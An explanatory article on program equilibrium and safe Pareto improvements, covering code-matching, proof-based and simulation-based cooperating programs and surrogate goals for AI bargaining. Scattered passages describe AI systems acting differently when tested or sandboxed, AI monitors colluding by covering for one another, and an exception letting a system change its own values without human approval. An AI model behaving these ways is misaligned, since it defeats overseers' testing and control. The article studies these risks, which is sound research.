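# Can program equilibrium and safe Pareto improvements secure cooperation between AI systems?

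## Program equilibrium: cooperation by matching code and by proof

Program equilibrium is a concept from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It applies when each party hands its decision to a computer program and the programs can read one another's code before they act. Parties who would otherwise have good reason to cheat one another can then sometimes cooperate, even if they meet only once. A related idea, the safe Pareto improvement, is a change to how the parties' agents play a game that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the game would have gone. Both ideas interest AI safety researchers because an AI system, unlike a person, has code that another party could in principle inspect.

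### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are as follows, with Row's first in each pair.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 2 rather than 1 against a defector. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, defection strictly dominates cooperation. Two players who follow their own interest therefore end up with 2 each. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. But moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would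 be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off.

In the program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs its own player's action. If Row submits p and Column submits q, Row plays p(q), Column plays q(p), and they receive the payoffs in the table. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by replacing only their own. The payoff table is the same as in the original game, but switching programs can change what the opponent does, which switching actions could not.

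Several people arrived at this setting independently. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace it to the 1980s. The economist Ken Binmore imagined players as idealised computers that exchange descriptions of themselves before play, but he still considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, cite a 1998 book by the economist Ariel Rubinstein that also treats this setting. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the name in *Program Equilibrium* and proved a general theorem about which outcomes such programs can sustain.

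### Matching code

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all describe the program now called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. CliqueBot never runs the other program, so it avoids an infinite regress in which each program tries to work out what the other will do. Tennenholtz credits the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file, and a computer can compare two files without executing either.

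Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Row submits any other program instead, Column's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects. Row then gets 1 if the new program cooperates, or 2 if it defects. Both are less than 3, so Row has no reason to switch, and the same holds for Column. The players therefore cooperate in a single play, without relying on reputation or a court.

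The argument depends on the program game's rule that Column's CliqueBot reads the program Row actually runs. If Row could show CliqueBot's code but run a program that always defects, Row would get 4 and mutual cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium.

Letting programs read each other's code makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. If one program always defects, the other can do no better than to defect as well.

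### What the folk theorem allows

Tennenholtz proved that, in any finite game, the payoffs available in program equilibrium are exactly the feasible combinations that give every player at least their threat point. A combination of payoffs is feasible if some strategies of the players, including randomised ones, produce it. A player's threat point is the most that player can secure when all the others try to minimise that player's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 2, because the harshest thing an opponent can do is defect and the best reply is to defect too. Economists call results like this folk theorems. The older ones concern games that the same players repeat many times, where the prospect of later punishment deters players from deviating, whereas programs can punish within a single play.

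The proof generalizes CliqueBot. The players settle on a target, and all of them submit the same program, which contains each player's part in the target and the strategies the others would use to punish any given player. The program compares the submitted texts and plays its owner's part in the target if they all match. If one player's text differs, it punishes that player.

In Filan's 2026 interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who works on cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a lopsided example. Row cooperates 60% of the time and Column always cooperates. Row's expected payoff is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, and Column's is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. Column would like to defect sometimes, but any change to its program makes Row's program defect, which leaves Column with at most 2. Column therefore does better to accept 2.2, so the arrangement is an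 equilibrium.

Row could demand more. If Row cooperates with probability p while Column always cooperates, Column gets 1 + 2p, which is at least 2 when p is at least one half. Row cannot always defect, because Column would then get 1 and could secure 2 by defecting.

The theorem therefore shows which outcomes are possible in equilibrium. These include 3 each, 2 each, 3.4 for one player and 2.2 for the other, and infinitely many other combinations. The theorem gives no reason to expect the players to settle on one equilibrium over another, which game theorists call the problem of equilibrium selection. Suppose Row submits the program that gives Row 3.4 and Column 2.2, while Column submits the program with the roles reversed. Because the texts differ, each program punishes the other player, and both get 2. Seeing each other's code gains them nothing because they didn't agree beforehand on what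 to write.

Later work has widened the range of equilibria. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) allowed arbitrary programs, including ones that never halt, by shrinking a player's payoff with each step of computation, and obtained a stronger folk theorem. If anything, this wider range makes it harder to select an equilibrium.

### Cooperation by proof

Even players who both want 3 each can fail to cooperate. An extra space in one program's text is enough to cause defection, as Oesterheld points out to Filan, and so is writing the same rule in a different order ("if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate"). Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of approved partners, but someone would have to work out in advance who belongs on it. Running the other program to see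 what it does is more flexible, but two programs that did this would run each other forever. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids the loop because, with a small probability, it cooperates without running the other program.

Barasz, Patrick LaVictoire and their colleagues developed another answer at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program cooperates with it, then cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. If those axioms yield only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, since it cooperates only with programs that cooperate back.

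It is much less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only on proof that the other will, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent. A 1955 result in logic, Löb's theorem, settles the matter. Write □P for "P has a proof" and ⊢ P for "the system proves P". Then:

If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove that a proof of P would guarantee P, then it can prove P itself. Even a sound system cannot prove this guarantee for every P. For example, let P be the statement 0 = 1. A system that could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" could also prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. So a consistent system cannot prove that conditional, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

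The condition holds for FairBot for a harmless reason, because its code makes it cooperate whenever there is a proof that the other program cooperates. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. From the code of the two programs, ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B.
2. Therefore ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and".
3. Anyone with a proof of A ∧ B can extract a proof of each half, so ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
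4. Lines 2 and 3 together give ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ A ∧ B.

So the proofs exist, both FairBots find them, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The derivation doesn't compare the two programs' texts, so the FairBots can differ in spacing, programming language, and to some extent even their axioms. The pair is also a program equilibrium. If Row replaces FairBot with another program, Column's FairBot cooperates only if the new program does too, and Row then gets 3. If Column's FairBot defects, Row gets at most 2.

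FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. This gets FairBot 3 when defecting would get it 4, and Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault. Their remedy is PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 4. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot, because FairBot defects against DefectBot.

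Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot's search finds no proof of cooperation, which in turn requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot therefore runs its DefectBot check in a stronger system that includes this assumption as an axiom. Among the proof-based programs that the paper studies, those that provably cooperate with FairBot and check only how the opponent acts toward them must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Avoiding this requires a check, like PrudentBot's, on how the opponent acts toward some third program.

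Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of CooperateBot, which always cooperates, with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold could say the virus is "cooperating" by not mutating into something worse, yet nobody feels bound to repay it by infecting friends. The defence seems weaker when the program acts for a person who bears the loss. They would answer that concern for that person belongs in the payoffs, and that the game may then no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

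They note that no program can be best against all opponents, since for any program one can write another that punishes it specifically. They answer "no, not yet" when asked whether rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, chiefly because the set-up assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly intractable amounts of computation.

### Proofs of limited length

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016; journal version 2019) studied a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs, which shows that the proof FairBot needs can fit within such a limit, even though it seems to require an endless series of proofs about proofs. In the theorem, □ₙP means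 "P has a proof of at most n characters", and p(k) is a statement about the number k. If the system proves for every k that □ₙp(k) → p(k), where n grows fast enough with k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

Two limited FairBots therefore cooperate once their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. The same holds for other pairs of programs, as long as each program cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate.

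Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the limited FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do against each other, and about 95% guessed that the searches would run out and both would defect. CUPOD reverses the rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Two CUPODs with large limits defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it, while DUPOC only protects itself.

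The reason is that Löb's theorem applies equally to cooperation and defection. Swapping the labels in the derivation above gives a proof of mutual defection for two programs that look for proofs of defection. Whatever such a pair tries to prove about each other becomes true, so a designer should have the program try to prove the desired outcome. The limit on proof length also matters. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot because no proof of DefectBot's defection is that short, but with a limit of a billion it finds the proof and defects.

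A serious objection to all of this is that searching through every possible string takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorems do not depend on the order of the search. If each program tries the known proof of mutual cooperation first, both finish in a fraction of a second. This is a good reply for programs written with one another's designs in mind. It helps much less with unfamiliar code, and even less with neural networks, because it is hard to prove such things about their behaviour.

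They left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, but conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Each program is the other with the two actions exchanged, but this symmetry was not enough to prove the conjecture, because the exchange leaves the proof checker inside both programs unchanged and nothing guaranteed that the checker treats the two actions alike.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026), for a proof system that they built to treat the two actions symmetrically. Its axioms state that one action has the number 0 and the other the number 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the two actions throughout any valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. This means a program's search succeeds exactly when its mirror image's search does, so the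 two programs always take opposite actions against each other. DUPOC and CUPOD are mirror images, so one cooperates and the other defects. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, with payoffs of 4 for DUPOC and 1 for CUPOD. This holds at every proof limit.

Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean, software that verifies each step of a formal proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but Lean checks every line regardless of who wrote it. Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an example in the 2022 paper, a program that defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. The program was supposed to cooperate with CooperateBot, but for large limits it defects against everyone.

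Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with limited proofs exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that uses a single limit for both of its searches. Two copies of it cooperate if each can prove, within that limit, that a search of the same size fails. Whether a proof that short exists is an open question in logic. If it doesn't, the copies defect against each other, and so do PrudentBot and DUPOC. The extra caution that lets PrudentBot profit from CooperateBot may therefore prevent it from cooperating with DUPOC and with its own copies.

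Duclaux and colleagues also simulated equilibrium selection. They started with populations of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD, and let those that earned more become more common. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every population that started from a random mix ended in full cooperation. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. In the eight-program game, DUPOC had a share of at least one ninth in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appeared in all of them. This is encouraging evidence that cooperation can prevail over defection, though the researchers chose the small library by hand. None of the eight programs randomises between cooperating and defecting, so the simulations do not test how players would choose between payoffs of 3 each and a bargain such as 3.4 for one and 2.2 for the other.

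## Cooperation by simulating the other program or measuring similarity

Proofs about code as opaque as a neural network are hard to find, but anyone with a copy of the code can run it. A program could therefore run the other program and copy its action.

This works well if only one player does it. Suppose Column knows that Row's program will run Column's program and copy its action. Column then gets 3 by submitting a program that cooperates and 2 by submitting one that defects, so Column cooperates. But if both players submit the copying program, each program keeps running the other, so neither ever chooses an action.

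### A chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoided an endless chain of simulations with the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain eventually ends. The last program to run cooperates, and each earlier program copies that action, including the one playing the real game.

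With ε = 0.1, the chain contains an average of 1/ε = 10 programs, counting the first. Suppose Column submits the ε-grounded FairBot and Row submits a program that always defects. Column's program cooperates 10% of the time and otherwise copies the defection, so Row expects 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2, which is less than the 3 Row would have got by cooperating.

Row could also submit a program that cooperates with some probability p. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, cooperating always costs a player 1, and the other player's cooperation is always worth 2. Column's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so Row expects

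2 − p + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) = 2 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

This increases with p when ε is below 1/2, so full cooperation is Row's best reply. Row is indifferent when ε is exactly 1/2 and does better to defect when it is higher. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when ε is above 0 and at most 1/2.

A smaller ε reduces a defector's gain but makes the chain longer. At ε = 0.01, a defector's expected payoff is only 2.02, but the chain averages 100 runs. Oesterheld agreed with Filan that much of this computation is wasted. He suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, pick the chain's length at random and compute the result directly.

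All of this assumes that a program acts the same way in a simulation as in the real game. A program that could detect simulation would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game, and get a payoff of 4. The program game rules this out by giving a program the same kind of input in both cases.

### The link to repeated games

The ε-grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts ten rounds on average. Against tit for tat, a player who always defects gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round. The average total is 22, or 2.2 per round, the same as the defector's expected payoff above. Tit for tat gets 1.9 per round, as does the ε-grounded FairBot against a defector.

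Oesterheld showed how to turn other strategies for two-player repeated games into programs in the same way. Each program inherits properties of its strategy, such as how far an opponent can exploit it. But the method only covers strategies that respond to the opponent's last move, which excludes strategies such as "grim trigger", which defects forever after a single defection.

Like the proof-based FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot fails to exploit CooperateBot. Oesterheld told Filan that this may not be much of a fault. An opponent might choose at random from a ladder of programs, with CooperateBot at the bottom and each higher program cooperating only with those that cooperate with the program one rung down. A program that defects against CooperateBot would then lose the cooperation of the next program up. Filan objected that most things in the world are more like a water bottle than a strategic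 opponent, and that people do submit badly written programs to tournaments. Oesterheld agreed that in a tournament one should mostly try to exploit such programs. Whether failing to exploit CooperateBot is a fault seems to depend on who is likely to have written the opponent.

### Three or more players

The obvious extension to two opponents is to run both of their programs. At ε = 0.1, each program then starts 1.8 new runs on average, so new runs appear faster than old ones stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calculates the probability h that the whole process halts. This happens if the program stops at once or if both of its simulations halt, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². For ε below 1/2, the relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1, h is 1/9, so the programs fail to finish eight times out of nine.

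A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random. This is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting punishes everybody. Cooper and colleagues give a different three-player game in which it fails:

- Players 2 and 3 each choose between cooperating, which gives all three players 3, and defecting, which gives 8 to the defector alone.
- Player 1 can do nothing, move 3 from player 2 to player 3, or move 3 from player 3 to player 2.

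If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If player 2 defects, player 2 gets 11, or 8 if player 3 defects in response. Player 2 ends up below 6 only if player 1 also takes 3 away from player 2. Player 1 therefore has to know whom to punish, but can't tell from simulating one opponent, because if player 2 defects in the simulation, player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3.

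Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the first number below ε marks the stopping point. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.52, 0.31, 0.07. Each program runs everyone's program, including its own, on the list without its first number, and again on the list without its first two. Programs whose list starts with 0.07 act immediately, and those whose list starts with 0.31 look back one round. This gives each program the full history of an imaginary repeated game, including who defected first. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so storing and reusing earlier results keeps the average running time finite. Without this, it would be infinite for small ε, even though the programs always halt.

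The shared list restores almost all of the folk theorem. Programs of this kind can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their threat point.

Without a shared list, each program has to run its simulations on its own private random numbers, so the actions it simulates can differ from what the others actually do. This does no harm in games where each action adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each player, whatever the others do. The three-player game above is such a game, and cooperation in it is an equilibrium for ε below 1/6. The mismatch becomes a problem when two players have to punish together.

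Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all cooperate. If pirate 1 defects, pirate 1 gets 14 unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. If the programs share random numbers, the other two can detect a defection together and both hire lawyers. If the random numbers are private, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4, so that each of the others independently detects the defection at most 3/4 of the time. They then both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1's expected share is at least 10.75. Pirate 1 also gets more than 10 if the others defect in return, so these programs cannot sustain full cooperation.

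Cooper and colleagues prove that even with more elaborate simulations, no set of programs can make the pirates cooperate fully if the programs only run one another's code and have no shared randomness. A program can detect a defection only when its own simulations go deeper than the defector's. To deter defection, pirate 2 would have to simulate more deeply than pirate 1 at least three-quarters of the time, pirate 1 would have to go deeper still, and so on without end, which is impossible for programs that halt. Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can sustain the pirates' cooperation because both of the other players can see a changed text at once.

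### Do the different FairBots cooperate with each other?

Two players might both want to cooperate but choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that the proof-based FairBot and the simulation-based ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. The proof-based FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so it cooperates if the proof-based FairBot does. A proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would therefore lead both programs to cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

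PrudentBot's check on how the other program treats DefectBot needs a small change, because the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε even against DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This version of PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.9 when ε = 0.1.

Researchers call these programs "robust", but as Oesterheld told Filan, this is an intuition with no formal definition. The idea is that a program should respond to what the other program does, not how it is written, and that small changes in behaviour should have small effects. For instance, if the opponent cooperates 95% of the time, an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 cooperates 95.5% of the time. How harshly a program should punish the missing 5% is less clear and probably depends on the game.

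### Measuring similarity

Simulation still requires a working copy of the other program. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied programs that each receive only a single number measuring how different the two programs are. One reason for this restriction is that full transparency would require at least one neural network to take in another at least as large as itself, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

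In the simplest example, each player picks a threshold, and the player's program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose Row lowers its threshold to 0.75, which makes the gap 0.25. Row's program then cooperates half the time, when its noise is at most 0.5, and Column's cooperates three-quarters of the time. Row gains 0.5 by cooperating less but loses 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 because Column cooperates less. Row's expected payoff is still 3, so it has no reason to lower its threshold to 0.75.

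Lowering the threshold reduces Row's cooperation twice as fast as Column's, because it makes Row's test stricter and widens the gap. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if each player gains at least twice as much from the other's cooperation as it loses by cooperating itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table the gain is exactly twice the loss, so cooperation is only just an equilibrium.

In other equilibria, both thresholds are 0.5 and both programs cooperate half the time, or both thresholds are 0 or lower and both programs always defect. The researchers prove a folk theorem in which any outcome that gives each player at least their threat point is an equilibrium under some signal, but the signal may have to be tailored to that outcome. They also consider more natural signals, which treat the players alike, are lowest for exact copies, and reveal little about very different programs.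 They prove that in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best equilibria under these signals give both players the same payoff, because a player who got less could copy the other's program. This rules out the bargain of 3.4 for one player and 2.2 for the other, which removes part of the equilibrium selection problem.

The researchers tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation gives each player −1 and full defection gives each −5. Two networks took turns training against each other's current version. All 26 pairs that started from random initializations ended at or near mutual defection. The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against both copies of itself and randomly generated networks. After that, 26 of 28 pairs ended up partly cooperating, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.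 This shows that networks can find such equilibria with the help of pretraining, though they lost much of their initial cooperation as they trained against each other. The payoffs also made cooperation unusually attractive, since a player gained five times as much from the other's cooperation as it lost by cooperating itself.

The method depends on a reliable measurement of similarity, because a player who could submit one network for comparison and then use another would be free to defect. A trusted mediator could compare the programs, or the agents could see that both programs came from the same code base.

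### Paying to simulate

Sometimes only one side can inspect the other, and only at a cost. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI system from the company Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. If Alice can't check what the system will do, she declines and neither gains anything.

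Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox and see what it will do. In the new equilibrium, Bobble's system defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it without checking. Alice expects $16,250 whether or not she simulates. Bobble expects $25,000 whether its system cooperates or defects, since defection succeeds only when Alice hasn't simulated it. If simulation cost $1,000, the system would defect only 1% of the time, but Alice would simulate just as often, because that probability depends on how much Bobble could gain from defection. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away also remains.

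Kovařík and colleagues prove that when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that takes few enough resources makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players. In other games, simulation can make both players worse off. Suppose two people could start a profitable business together, but one of them could then simulate the other's choice of password and steal the money. The potential victim would refuse to take part, and both would be better off if simulation took too many resources to be worth using.

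This kind of simulation would not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Kovařík and colleagues assume that the player who simulates then chooses the action with the highest payoff for itself, which is always to defect. The ε-grounded FairBot can reward cooperation because its code commits it to copying the action it sees in the simulation.

Alice also needs the system in the sandbox to be the one that will manage her money. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party could supply fake code or change the code afterwards, and that a capable AI system might be able to tell a simulation from a real interaction. They also assume that a simulation reveals the exact action the system will take, even when it chooses at random.

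### Partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues vary how much each program learns about the other. In their model, a program receives a probability for each program it might be facing. It cooperates if the probability that it is facing a program it would be willing to cooperate with is at least a certain threshold, which they call its caution. With a caution of 0.8, for example, DUPOC cooperates only if there is at least an 80% probability that it is facing a program it can prove would cooperate with it.

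They tested this with the same eight programs as in their full-transparency simulations. One set of signals made programs harder to tell apart the more alike they behaved, and another did so the more alike their code was. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removed. For each level of transparency and caution, they listed the equilibria and repeated the population simulations.

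Cooperation emerged abruptly as transparency rose. With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on code. Programs with a caution of 1 needed full transparency to cooperate. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled.

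The exact thresholds probably matter less than the general pattern. The experiments used payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection, with each player gaining three times as much from the other's cooperation as it loses by cooperating itself. They also assumed one answer to an open question about proof lengths. Under the opposite answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single clean threshold.

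Duclaux and colleagues don't welcome this cooperation, because they have in mind AI systems meant to check one another, where "cooperation" would mean covering for each other. A designer might want to limit what such systems can learn about one another.

The signals in these experiments are honest by construction, and the list of programs is fixed, so nobody can write a new program that defects while looking like DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if both players can always change what their program does without changing what the other program observes, the only outcomes a pair of programs can sustain in equilibrium are the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means mutual defection, however much else the signal reveals. They give the example of a program tested on sample inputs, which can pass every test and still defect in the real interaction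 if it can tell the two apart.

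## Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals

Even with full access to each other's code, two players can fail to cooperate because they want different equilibria, as when both hold out for a payoff of 3.4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Proposing that each get 3 doesn't help if each expects the other to give way. In a safe Pareto improvement, the parties agree only on how to make a failure to settle this dispute less harmful.

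### The Demand Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. A country with an army can invade a country without one. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each pair.

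| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bobbesia does, Aliceland gets more from either armed action than from either unarmed one, and the same holds for Bobbesia. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left corner. Each country would like to demand while the other refrains, but if both demand, they fight a war and get −3 each.

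Each parliament appoints a commission to make this decision on its behalf. It trusts the commission's judgement more than its own and can't predict what the commission will do. By default, each parliament would simply tell its commission to do its best.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose different instructions. Both commissions must do without an army, and must treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions therefore play for these payoffs:

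| | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand, unarmed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, unarmed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs match those in the first table where both countries are armed, so the commissions face the same choice as before. But if both make unarmed demands, each country still actually gets 1. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the matching one, because a country that disarmed alone would risk an invasion and a payoff of −5.

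The argument makes two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing such actions from the game doesn't change what they do. Second, they play isomorphic games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. A commission that would have demanded with an army will therefore demand without one, and one that would have refrained will still refrain. The only difference for the countries is that a clash gives them 1 each instead of −3.

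Suppose each commission demands with probability 1/4, as in the game's only symmetric equilibrium. War then has a probability of 1/16, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. Raising the payoff by 4 in that case adds 4/16, which brings the expected payoff to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these probabilities to agree to the change, because they gain a lot if war was likely and lose nothing if it was impossible. Neither has to admit that its commission might have backed down.

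Let Π(G) be the outcome that the representatives would reach in a game G. The original players can't predict this outcome. A changed game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on G if, for every way of playing that fits the two assumptions, Π(G′) gives every original player at least as much as Π(G), by that player's own original payoffs. Finding an SPI from these assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large game. It becomes much easier if the players may invent new actions and attach any feasible payoffs to them.

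### Surrogate goals

A party that expects threats can sometimes make a similar change alone. Suppose Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business. Bob has an AI agent that handles such demands. He gives the agent a surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money, which it cares about as much as preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

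According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 post. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann describes a surrogate goal as a "honeypot" that draws threats away from what the agent originally valued.

The Center studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. It favours SPIs, according to DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), because they don't require the parties to agree on what a fair deal is or to change their demands. Raising demands would make conflict more likely, and lowering them would invite exploitation.

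The Center expects AI systems to use SPIs by default, but worries that developers or early AI systems could rule them out by accident. For instance, developers might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war had wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans. This example seems weak, because by then most of what the developers wanted to protect would be gone, and a system with bad values might abuse the exception.

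### A test in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary one. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to each threat.

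They tried four methods on older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The simplest was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The second was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 (train it further) on examples that paired surrogate threats with its usual responses to ordinary ones. In the third, the model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version in a fresh context. Because the final step didn't mention burning money, the model couldn't refuse on the grounds that burning money is harmless. The fourth added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

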